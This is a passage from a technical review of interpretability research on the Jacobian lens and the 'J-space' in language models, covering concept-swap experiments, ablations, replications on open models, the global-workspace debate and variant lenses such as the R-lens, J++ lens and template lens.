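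A shared theme could explain why the interventions worked for countries. "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" are all associated with China, so a general push towards China-related words would make all three more likely, and the question would determine which one the model predicted.

*JLence*, a small reproduction of the experiments on open models, includes a useful control. On Gemma-2-9b, the swap from France to China changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency as expected. The experimenter then applied the same swap to a question about Germany's capital, which it should have left alone. The results differed between models:

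| Model | Result of the France-to-China swap on the Germany question |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Probability of "Berlin" fell from 48% to 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of "Beijing" stayed at about 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b | "Beijing" replaced "Berlin", with a probability of 72% |

In the smallest and largest of these models, the swap acted as though it replaced any European country with China. Overlapping lens vectors could cause this. Suppose the vectors for France and Germany have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, and the vector for China is perpendicular to both. An activation equal to the Germany vector then has a weight of 0.6 on the France vector and 0 on the China vector. The swap replaces 0.6 times the France vector with 0.6 times the China vector, even though the text never mentioned France. We don't know whether the Claude results would pass the same control for every pair of countries.

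### Replications on other models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia worked from an advance draft of the paper and replicated some of its results on Qwen3.6-27B. They fitted their lens on only 25 prompts. Because Qwen is weaker than Claude, they expected similar broad patterns more than matching numbers.

Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens, and one token can hold a whole phrase. On ambiguous text, the lens often showed phrases such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean") and 这句话 ("this sentence"). After "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, these phrases appeared first, and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. The phrases were also common on crossword clues and wordplay, and much rarer in Wikipedia articles. Adding text that made the genre clear made them less prominent.

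One interpretation is that the phrases represent the model's process of identifying the kind of text it was given. Steering against them impaired the model's recognition of the context more than the comparison conditions did. But the team selected its example completions by hand, and the phrases may be signs or by-products of confusion rather than part of resolving it. Negative steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the vector's meaning. Nanda describes the finding as preliminary.

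Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, reran a broad set of the experiments on the same Qwen model and on two smaller models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, which pass activations through the same layers several times.

| Test | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming: replacement in top five | 88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Two-hop swaps | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
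| One swap under many questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Naming an injected thought | Most trials | None | 31% | None |

Qwen came close to the Claude results on the two tests of hidden concepts. Some of the low figures reflect the models' limited abilities. Without any intervention, Huginn answered only 25 of the 90 two-hop questions correctly, and Qwen answered 57. The failure to report injected thoughts is harder to explain this way. Of 101 injected concepts, the highest-ranked was only 173rd among Qwen's possible next words. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training, which required a usable prediction after every pass through the layers, but the three models differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

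Their ablations support the claim that the effects are specific to the concept. Removing the lens vector of the concept in the question changed 10 of Qwen's 36 correct answers, while removing an unrelated word's vector changed none. But the right swap strength varied widely between models. Doubling it raised Claude's successes from 76 to 101 but reduced Ouro's from 73 to 14 and Huginn's from 25 to 2.

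### Why some swaps fail

At normal strength, 116 of the 192 swaps on Claude failed. Gurnee and colleagues found that most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the swap. They measured a concept's presence by its workspace loading, which is the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's lens vector in an unmodified run, averaged over the positions of the concept and the answer. Countries had the highest loading and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest loading and swapped poorly.

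Part of this relationship follows from the swap formula. If $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the activation's weights on the source and target vectors, the swap changes the activation by

$$\Delta h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

When both weights are close to zero, the swap barely changes the activation, so it is unlikely to change the answer. A low loading therefore predicts failure even if a larger step along the same direction would succeed. Comparing steps of equal size for strongly and weakly loaded concepts would show how much of the pattern remains.

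The failures have two possible explanations. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space. Or it may represent them in directions that the lens vectors for number words don't match, in which case the lens has found the wrong directions and the calculation may still work as it does for countries.

Wang and Reid also found that number-word swaps failed in all 48 trials on each of the two smaller models. In Ouro, the lens vectors for number words were very similar (average cosine similarity 0.64), which makes $v_t - v_s$ shorter. But the vectors for months were slightly more similar, and 16 of 48 month swaps succeeded, so similarity alone can't explain the failures.

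For other kinds of words, there is evidence that the lens vectors miss information that is in the activation and that the model uses. Zahedi and colleagues tested prompts for a word's antonym or French translation. Swaps along lens vectors almost never worked, but copying the whole activation from a prompt containing the new word succeeded 80 to 88 percent of the time. The lower the lens ranked a word at its own token, the less the swap's change resembled the change made by copying.

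Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since a word like "flat", with 24 listed senses, affects later text differently in different contexts. The lens can read such a word better after the model has resolved its sense, but by then it may be too late to intervene. In Gemma, later tokens already contained the information by about layer 21, and swaps at the word's own token stopped working, but the lens did not rank "comfortable" among its top five words until layer 23.

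Names that span several tokens cause a similar problem. Swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", did not change Claude's answer about a composer's nationality.

The lens may miss relations between concepts even when it finds the concepts themselves. *A Bag of Concepts* (2026) tested whether interventions in the J-space could change which concept fills which role, such as who did something and who it happened to. The interventions did not change how the models assigned the roles, but in two of the three models, steering along the same directions at the same places had a small effect on what the model said about roles.

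## Does a sensitive direction carry the meaning its label suggests?

When an experimenter swapped "France" for "China" in Gemma-2-9b, the model also named Beijing as the capital of Germany. The direction labeled "France" clearly affected that answer, but it can't have represented only France. To say that a model "is thinking about France" is to make four separate claims about a direction:

| Claim | How to test it |
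|---|---|
| Sensitivity: pushing the activation along the direction would change the output | Compute the Jacobian, or steer |
| Presence: the activation has a component along the direction now | Take the dot product, or use sparse decomposition |
| Use: the model relies on that component for this task | Ablate or swap the component and repeat the task |
| Meaning: the label names what the component represents | Compare contexts where the label fits with contexts where it doesn't |

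Adding a direction can change a model's output even if the original activation didn't contain it. For example, Claude reports a thought about lightning when researchers add the lens vector for "lightning" to an activation that had no such component. A label can also rank high in a readout when the task doesn't depend on it, as "Spanish" can. Even when a model does use a component, the label may not describe what it is used for. Gemma used the component along "France" to answer a question about Germany.

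A lens readout multiplies sensitivity vectors by the current activation, so it is evidence only that a direction is present in the activation and that the model's predictions are sensitive to it. An ordinary probe shows only presence, which is why Shafran and Geva restricted their causal probes to sensitive directions. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, also warns that reading a concept from an activation doesn't establish that the model uses it.

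### The language of a passage

Gurnee and colleagues tested use with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The researchers then swapped the lens vector for the true language with that of another language at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

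| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

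"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four kinds of task. Across the eight passages, the model's reports and inferences changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed. A word's presence in a readout therefore doesn't show that the task depends on it.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the model uses the "Spanish" direction when it continues the passage. The swap left the passage intact, so the model could still use attention to get the language from its words. A model that combined several clues would keep writing Spanish after losing one of them. A stricter test would also make the swap at the tokens of the passage and the continuation.

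### The width of a line

Language models can continue a text with lines of the same width, so they must track how many characters a line contains. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven passages to test whether this count appears in the J-space. The model had to continue the text, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number's name. The researchers intervened by replacing each number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties.

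For one passage, the model gave the count as 46 before the swap and 65 after it (an exact replacement would have given 66). When asked for the count's first letter, its answer changed from F to S. Numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions when the question asked for the count, and at even more when it asked for the first letter, although that answer contains no number. When the model continued the text instead of answering a question, it still broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout and the swap had no effect.

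The swap was almost certain to have no effect on line breaks, because it barely changes an activation that contains little of either concept. But the model still broke its lines correctly, so it must have tracked the width in a form that the lens didn't reveal. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

A test with parts of speech gave a similar result. When asked for the next word of a passage, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When asked what part of speech would come next, the word appeared at three positions.

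### Removing ten lens vectors at a time

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed each activation's components along its ten most active lens vectors, at every position in a band of layers. They kept the components for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer.

With the heaviest ablation, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while predictions on ordinary text usually changed much less. Among 14 tasks also tested, scores barely changed on multiple-choice exams, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment or grammar, and picking the odd one out. On trivia, translation, summarization, analogies, ciphers and sonnets, Sonnet 4.5's scores fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Ablation reduced math scores less when the model wrote out its steps.

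Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing doesn't, though they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. But the groups also differ in the kind of answer they require. In most of the robust tasks, the model chooses between options or copies from the text, while in most of the fragile ones it has to produce the answer itself. Multiple-choice exams and trivia both require factual knowledge, but the ablation hurt performance only on trivia. Sparing the most likely next tokens protects the next word of an answer, but the ablation may still have removed words the model needed later. Asking the same trivia questions with and without answer options would help separate these explanations.

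Ablation can also show that the J-space matters without showing what it represents. *A Bag of Concepts* used sentences such as one in which a doctor treats a nurse, or the reverse. Linear classifiers tried to tell from the activation at the end of the sentence who had done what to whom:

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy across three models |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 98–99% |
| Everything outside the J-space component | 95–98% |
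| Random subspace of the same size as the J-space component | 59–64% |
| J-space component | 57–59% |

The J-space component therefore seems to contain almost no readable information about roles. Yet in Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing ten lens vectors at one person's token cut accuracy on role questions from 99 to 74 percent. Removing a random subspace had almost no effect, and the model could still identify which person matched a profession. Full accuracy on role questions therefore depended on the J-space, even though classifiers couldn't read roles from it at that token either. In the other two models, removing lens vectors caused no damage specific to roles.

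### What 10 percent of the variance means

The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what random vectors explain, but this doesn't mean that it holds a tenth of the model's information or has only a tenth of the influence on the output.

Variance measures how much an activation's values change, not whether later layers use them. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers use only the second. The second coordinate then accounts for all of the activation's effect on the output, but only 10 percent of its variance. If we divide the first coordinate by 10, its variance falls to 0.09 and the second coordinate's share rises to 92 percent, but the model's output stays the same.

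The share also depends on how many lens vectors are allowed, since enough of them could typically reconstruct any activation. The 10 percent figure means only that a short list of words reconstructs the activation poorly.

The rest of the activation contains the information about roles and presumably the line-width count. Gurnee and colleagues also examined features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. Only a small fraction of these features aligned with the J-space, and the others were mostly about syntax and other low-level details.

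The evidence that the J-space is especially influential comes from the swaps in which a concept vector's small J-space component had most of the effect, not from the J-space's low share of variance.

### The limits of one-word labels

The lens takes its labels from the vocabulary, so it can name a concept directly only if a single token stands for it. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes directions built for longer names. Swaps using these directions produced the intended answer in 28 to 61 percent of trials, depending on the model and the lens.

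Many labels can also stand for one idea. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer. After Claude had read only "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When a list came from one category, nearly all of its words, including those Claude had not yet read, were present after the first few items. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. In the animal list, "whale" is therefore better understood as part of a label for animals in general than as a thought about whales.

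A label can name the right topic without showing why the topic is there. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the readout at several layers. In a larger set of such tests, the target words almost never appeared without an instruction. But telling the model to ignore a concept also made it appear, though less often, and mentioning a concept could work almost as well as telling the model to focus on it. So "orange" in a readout doesn't show that the model is deliberately concentrating on oranges.

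Other entries make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content they failed to recognize, and they haven't measured how common such entries are.

False positives that make sense are harder to spot. Listing ten words at each of 25 layers and 100 positions gives 25,000 entries for one short text, so a reader who searches long enough can find words to support many different interpretations. Choosing the words in advance and counting how often they appear in comparison texts reduces this risk.

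Researchers who study image classifiers had a similar problem with saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that alters the backward pass, still outlined the object after the upper layers were randomized, much as a simple edge detector would. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", even if it has nothing to do with how the network reached that answer.

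Word lists can mislead in the same way, because "web" and "legs" will look relevant to any text about spiders. One could run a comparable check by randomizing some of the model's layers, refitting the lens and seeing whether the relevant words disappear. Swaps are a stricter test than judging whether the words look plausible, because the model's answer has to change to a particular new one.

### Strong directions without a clear name

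The lens finds a direction for a given word. Singular vectors are selected for their large effect on the output, so the researcher has to work out what they mean afterwards. The analyst who studied Gemma-4-31B tried to interpret the directions at layer 30 that ranked as most influential on the corrected measure, first by looking at which tokens each direction promoted and then by steering along it.

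The strongest direction mainly promoted British spellings one way and corporate language the other. Steering along it had broader effects than a label based on these tokens, such as national spelling or business, would suggest. When continuing an article about an English village, the model wrote about the manor and its lords with positive steering, and about new homes and businesses with negative steering. In a character profile, it invented a gentle Hungarian teacher or an American cancer specialist, depending on the sign of the steering. With strong positive steering, it even turned a multiplication problem into an old-fashioned dialogue about a clever boy. The analyst's best guess was that the direction represents the kind of document the text comes from.

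The second direction was harder to name. One side promoted academic and legal language. The analyst couldn't find a single label for the other side, which promoted "yummy", "grandma" and "Pokemon" but also "booze" and "sexy". Steering a tenancy agreement towards this side produced childlike sentences about who fixes the roof and, at higher strength, a ban on pets "no matter how cute they are".

These are selected examples from an unfinished analysis, and strong steering can distort text in ways that have little to do with a direction's meaning. Even so, we should expect influential directions to be hard to name. Directions rank higher when they change many predictions at once, as a direction that changes the kind of document would, since the kind of document affects almost every word. A direction can therefore have a strong, reproducible effect without corresponding to any one concept.

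### Is the J-space a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues also labeled the J-space as a whole, comparing it to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of these processes. The workspace can hold only a little information at once, so potential contents compete for entry. In a later version of the theory, entry is a sudden, all-or-none transition called ignition.

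Gurnee and colleagues claim the J-space has many of the same functions. The model can report its contents, adjust them when instructed, reason with them and use them to answer different questions, while more routine processing doesn't depend on it. They also found structural similarities. In the workspace layers, MLPs amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads were especially good at copying lens vectors from one position to another. Disabling the top 1 percent of these heads reduced how often Claude named an injected thought from 54 to 9 percent, but disabling random heads did not reduce it.

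Their claim is about access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and speech. They take no position on what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience feels like. They also don't claim that language models have the brain's architecture. They found no evidence of separate specialized modules, and a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass. Anthropic's public summary is less cautious and describes Claude's internals as organized "in a way that is reminiscent of our own minds".

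When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space while Claude narrated its stream of consciousness, the narration became detached and mechanical. The same ablation had a similar effect on Claude's descriptions of other people's experiences. The J-space therefore contributes to how Claude writes about experience, but the result is not evidence that Claude has experiences.

#### Ignition and shared mechanisms

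Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They helped develop the version of the theory that includes ignition, and objected that an early draft hadn't demonstrated ignition.

A later experiment blended the embeddings of two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38 on the scale of 100, it stayed close to one country as the blend changed, then switched abruptly to the other. This resembles ignition, but it isn't specific to the J-space, because the full activation switched almost as sharply. Other researchers had already found flat regions with sharp edges when they moved activations from one prompt to another.

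In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms. The further claim that this stream works like the workspace in the theory needs even more evidence. The lens selects vectors for their effect on the output, so we might expect those vectors to have large effects inside the model too, even if each worked through a different mechanism.

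One control for the attention heads was a rotated copy of the lens vectors, which keeps their lengths and the angles between them. This control doesn't address the objection, because rotating the vectors also removes the effect on the output that the lens selected them for. A better control would use directions that affect the output just as strongly but that the lens didn't select, perhaps including ones like those in Gemma-4-31B.

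#### Simpler explanations

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the lens mainly measures how easily the model can report something. On this view, ignition is just the model settling on one interpretation of an ambiguous input, and broadcasting means only that later layers are more likely to use easily reported information. He points out that the logit lens, a more direct measure of reportability, finds much of the same structure.

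This explanation is incomplete, because a direction can influence the model's reasoning without being equally good at making the model say the corresponding word. In tests by Zahedi and colleagues, lens vectors redirected the model's inferences at layers where they were poor at making it say the words they represent.

Hoel also questions the division of the model into early, workspace and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues based it partly on whether the same pairs of tokens have similar lens vectors in different layers, and they call their choice of the upper boundary "somewhat post-hoc". An analysis that Hoel cites found no sharp blocks of layers in open models, though it wasn't an exact replication. The result may depend on how researchers measure similarity. In Gemma-4-31B, the expected blocks appeared when the analyst included the gain of the final normalization, but the pattern was quite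 different without it.

Nanda prefers to call the J-space an approximation to working memory. A model that computes an answer in several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere. If many later components use the same result, storing it in a consistent format is efficient, while a result with only one use can have its own format. This would explain the successful swaps and the line-width experiment without relying on ignition or making any claim about consciousness. Ostrow and colleagues also take no position on the workspace, and explain the lens's behavior by the fact that it favors directions with consistent effects.

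Competition for limited space would be better evidence for a workspace, because this kind of working memory can exist without such competition. In the list experiments, animal words largely disappeared from the readout after a single color word, but they may no longer have been useful to the model once the topic changed. In a more direct test, Claude had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic and holding an unrelated concept in mind at the same time. Dehaene and Naccache describe the interference as moderate and say it remains unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

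## Which changes make the readouts more accurate?

Barez and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens gives noisy readouts in early layers and can name only concepts that fit in a single token. The noise could mean that early layers contain nothing the model could express in words, or that the lens misses what is there. Several groups have modified the method to see whether the readouts improve.

### How to score a readout

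Researchers score a lens on prompts with a known hidden concept, such as "Mars" in the question about the color of the fourth planet. Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they counted the concept as found if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at one chosen position in any layer. They plotted the share of concepts found against $\log k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the concept first at some layer.

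That score rewards finding the concept once. Two other papers use similar prompts but score a lens on how often it finds the concept. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) measures the share of layers at which the concept is in the top ten. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan and colleagues) counts the combinations of layer and position at which it is. Suppose one lens ranks "Mars" first at one of 40 layers, another ranks it eighth at 20 of them, and both rank it outside the top ten at all their other layers. The first lens does better on the best-layer score, but the second does better on the share of layers, with 50 percent against 2.5 percent.

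None of these scores penalizes false positives. A lens that showed "Mars" before the model had computed it would score no worse on any of them, and better on the last two. Comparisons with unrelated prompts, as well as interventions, would help catch this.

There is now a dedicated benchmark, WorkspaceBench. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the many kinds of lens, recommends the WorkspaceBench introduction for learning what tasks a lens should do well on. The gains described below come from each group's own tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

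A lens's accuracy at predicting the model's answer is a poor measure of whether it finds intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that their Jacobian lens was the worst of three at predicting the output but the best at finding intermediates. In *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens predicted the answer less accurately than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and it ranked the correct answer in the thousands at most of them. Fitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. According to the same paper, the Jacobian lens also lost on the task its theory favors, which is a more serious objection, at least for a model this small.

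A change can improve the score by estimating the averaged Jacobian more precisely or by measuring a different quantity. Using more prompts only makes the estimate more precise, and beyond 10 prompts it raises the score only modestly. Imprecision therefore probably isn't the main problem, although a score taken from the best layer would hardly change if the early layers improved.

### Current or later positions

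Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that differed in the target layer, the target positions and the treatment of attention. They averaged each version using both the mean and the median. All performed about equally well, though the mean and the penultimate layer did slightly better. Leaving out the first few tokens of each text, or positions followed by punctuation, didn't help much either.

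A comparison on Qwen3-8B shows larger differences between tasks. Yan and colleagues fitted every version on the same 200 texts. The numbers are the average count of layer and position combinations at which the concept was in the top ten:

| Jacobians used | Two-step questions | Other languages | Misspelled words | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of positions | 16.6 | 40.1 | 14.4 | 18.7 |
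| Same position only | 13.3 | 33.6 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 16.8 | 30.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Top 50% by energy | 15.6 | 38.5 | 15.7 | 18.6 |
| Top 20% by energy | 16.4 | 48.4 | 19.0 | 22.1 |
| Top 10% by energy | 15.8 | 47.4 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Top 1% by energy | 13.3 | 31.6 | 15.7 | 16.5 |

On two-step questions, using only later positions works as well as using all pairs of positions, while using only the same position does 20 percent worse. This fits Nanda's view that later tokens account for most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. On misspelled words, using only the same position works better than using only later ones, perhaps because the correct spelling matters mostly for the next word or two. The two choices measure different effects, and neither makes the estimate less noisy. Which effect is more useful depends on the concept.

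### Freezing attention

In one version of the lens, Gurnee and colleagues held the attention weights fixed by setting the gradients through the queries and keys to zero.

The readouts stayed about as accurate, but ablating the resulting lens vectors sometimes changed the model's predictions more. So a change to the lens can improve its directions for intervening without making its readouts more accurate. One possible reason is that derivatives through the softmax in attention are among the least reliable for large steps, and an ablation can be a large step.

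### Keeping only the largest Jacobians

Yan and colleagues argue that pairs of positions with little Jacobian energy (the squared size of their Jacobian) mainly add noise, so they built a lens from only the highest-energy pairs. Keeping the top 20 percent raised the average score by 18 percent. The score rose by about a third on misspelled words and on the order of arithmetic operations, but not on two-step questions.

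The noise explanation doesn't fit all the rows. Dropping the weaker half of the pairs had no effect on the average score, and the gain appeared only when the filter also removed pairs with moderate energy. The filter also changes what the lens measures, because many of the high-energy pairs are at the same or neighboring positions. The filtered lens therefore gives more weight to the immediate future, and it did settle on the next token slightly earlier in the network. This shift can't fully explain the gain either, since using only same-position pairs lowered the concept score.

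Large Jacobians seem to contain useful information. A median limits the influence of extreme values, but it was no better than the mean in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison. However, the gain from filtering was measured on one model and reported without error bars. Yan and colleagues scored only readouts, so it is unknown whether the filtered vectors also work better in swaps.

### The R-lens

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda kept the averaging but changed the backward pass. A single gated MLP unit that computes $\mathrm{Swish}(a)\,b$ illustrates why. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the output is 5.28. The Jacobian lens multiplies derivatives by the activation itself. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by the output's derivative with respect to each, then adding the results, gives about 11.8, more than twice the output. This sum counts the whole product once for each factor, and the term for $a$ is larger still because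 Swish is steeper at 2 than the line from the origin to that point on its curve.

The R-lens borrows three rules from layerwise relevance propagation:

- Treat the scale factor in normalization as a constant.
- Treat the sigmoid inside Swish as a constant, as in Golden's detached Jacobian.
- Halve the gradient that goes to each factor of a gated product.

In the example, $a$ and $b$ now contribute 2.64 each, and their sum equals the actual output. The rules only block or scale parts of the gradient, so they add almost no computation and don't change the model's forward pass. They also leave gradients through attention unchanged. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, Blank and colleagues also froze the choice of MLPs.

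The R-lens is better understood as measuring how much the current activation contributes to the output than as reducing the errors that build up down through the layers, which is how its paper describes the benefit. The ordinary gradient is already exact for small changes to the activation, and the R-lens predicts their effects less accurately, as does Golden's detached Jacobian. Because the R-lens measures contribution instead, it would differ from the Jacobian lens even with unlimited data.

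#### Earlier and cleaner readouts

Blank and colleagues found that the R-lens beat the Jacobian lens on every model they tested except the smallest of each type. The advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. For some mixture-of-experts models, they tried several multipliers for an MLP that is always active. If they chose the multiplier by its test score, some of the gain could come from this tuning.

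In their examples, concepts appear much earlier:

| Token | Concept | First layer, R-lens | First layer, Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| "Jordan" | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| "aganst" | against | 4 | Never |

The R-lens also returned far fewer meaningless tokens in early layers. At "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th.

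Blank and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain representations the model could verbalize, and that the Jacobian lens misses them. The examples alone don't establish this, because "Japan" at layer 2 may be little more than an association with the word "sushi", which could appear even if the model hasn't started on the question. Their ablations are stronger evidence. On 30 two-step questions, they removed the intermediate concept's direction at the second-to-last token and had the model answer each question eight times. Removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing Jacobian-lens or logit-lens directions in nearly all models. When they removed directions from only the first half of the layers, this held for all but the two smaller mixture-of-experts models.

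In this case, better readouts came with stronger interventions. Removing an unrelated word's R-lens direction would show how much of the damage is specific to the concept. The result is for ablation, which removes what an activation currently contributes, and the R-lens was built to estimate that contribution. It may not hold for steering, because only the Jacobian-lens vector is guaranteed to have the largest average first-order effect for its length.

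When a model's layers are divided into blocks by comparing the lens vectors of different layers, at least some of the boundaries depend on the lens. Qwen3.6-27B had four or five blocks with the Jacobian lens and two or three with the R-lens.

Anyone can repeat the comparison with *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a Hugging Face collection that has pairs of the two lenses for eight models. Both lenses in a pair use the same 25 prompts and target layer, so they differ only in the backward pass.

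### The J++ lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, start from the observation that some positions have very noisy gradients, which spoil an average that weights all positions equally. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a Jacobian $J_k$ to each cluster and combine them:

$$J_{++} = \sum_k w_k J_k$$

If each weight $w_k$ were the cluster's share of all positions, this would be the ordinary average. The J++ lens uses learned weights instead, which in practice mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters spurious tokens out of the finished list.

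The J++ lens is still one matrix per layer, so it is a drop-in replacement for the Jacobian lens. But because it applies the same matrix to every activation, it can't use a cluster's own Jacobian to read activations in that cluster more accurately. In the two-token model, clustering could separate the contexts where the ReLU is on from those where it is off, and each cluster would have an exact Jacobian. The J++ lens would then mix the two Jacobians again and apply the same mixture in both contexts.

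Ayonrinde and Lindsey found in their tests that the J++ lens identified intermediate concepts more reliably than either the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. The J++ lens and the R-lens both use relevance propagation, so the J++ lens's advantage over the R-lens must come from the weights or the token filter. Which one it is matters for interventions, because discarding bad clusters changes every lens vector and could make swaps more effective, while filtering tokens moves the right word up the list without changing its vector.

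Discarding clusters is the clearest case of noise reduction among these changes, but it could also remove concepts that matter mainly at the discarded positions. The ordinary lens describes average effects over all the text it was fitted on, whereas the J++ lens covers only the kinds of position that yield good readouts.

### Lenses tuned to a frequency

An effect that changes sign from one token to the next cancels in the average over later positions. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that can recover it. With $K_{c,\tau}$ for the Jacobian in context $c$ to the position $\tau$ tokens later, and $H$ for the number of later positions:

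$$J^{\omega} = \mathbb{E}_c\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} e^{-i\omega\tau}\,K_{c,\tau}$$

At $\omega = 0$ this is the ordinary average over later positions. At $\omega = \pi$ the factor alternates between −1 and 1. A push that changes some output by 1, −1, 1 and −1 at the next four positions therefore has an average effect of 0 at $\omega = 0$ and −1 at $\omega = \pi$. Values of $\omega$ between 0 and $\pi$ pick out slower cycles. The highest $\omega$ a lens can use is $\pi$, because a text has no positions between one token and the next.

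Ostrow and colleagues demonstrated this selectivity on their task with hidden variables that move around rings. A frequency-tuned lens is meant to detect information that the ordinary lens averages away by design, not to correct an error in the ordinary lens. In natural text, that might include grammatical information that changes with every word, but the resulting word lists could be hard to interpret because each word would represent an influence that keeps reversing direction.

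### Words and phrases of several tokens

All of these lenses still have one vector per token. Using the gradient of a whole word's probability to get a vector for a multi-token word is difficult, because the probability of the second token depends on the model having already produced the first. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem with what they call a template lens.

They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each end just before a given word would naturally appear. For each word $w$, they averaged the model's activations at the end of its passages to get $\mu_w$, then computed

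$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the other words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. $t_w$ is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to output $w$ from contexts where it isn't. The template lens measures association rather than influence, because the conditions of Stein's lemma, under which $t_w$ would be an average gradient, don't hold.

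The template lens solves the Jacobian lens's problem with words longer than one token. Where the Jacobian lens showed the fragment "phot", the template lens showed "photosynthesis". Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the first tokens of their names had not produced this change. On 126 multi-step prompts with hidden concepts of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens found longer concepts far less often than shorter ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Success rates for swaps on 112 pairs of concepts followed the same pattern.

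For single tokens, the two lenses perform similarly. The template lens was slightly worse at readouts and somewhat better at swaps on these prompts, but better at readouts and worse at swaps on the original set of 50 two-step questions. These small differences are not evidence that a lens with better readouts also has better swaps.

The template lens, like the tuned lens, learns from associations and has some of the same weaknesses. It sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate step. A few words appear in its readouts on a large share of unrelated texts, and Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the vocabulary. Even at the last layer, the lens's top ten words included the word the model was about to say only 67 percent of the time. The lens also needs a few hundred forward passes for each word, and researchers have to choose the words in advance.

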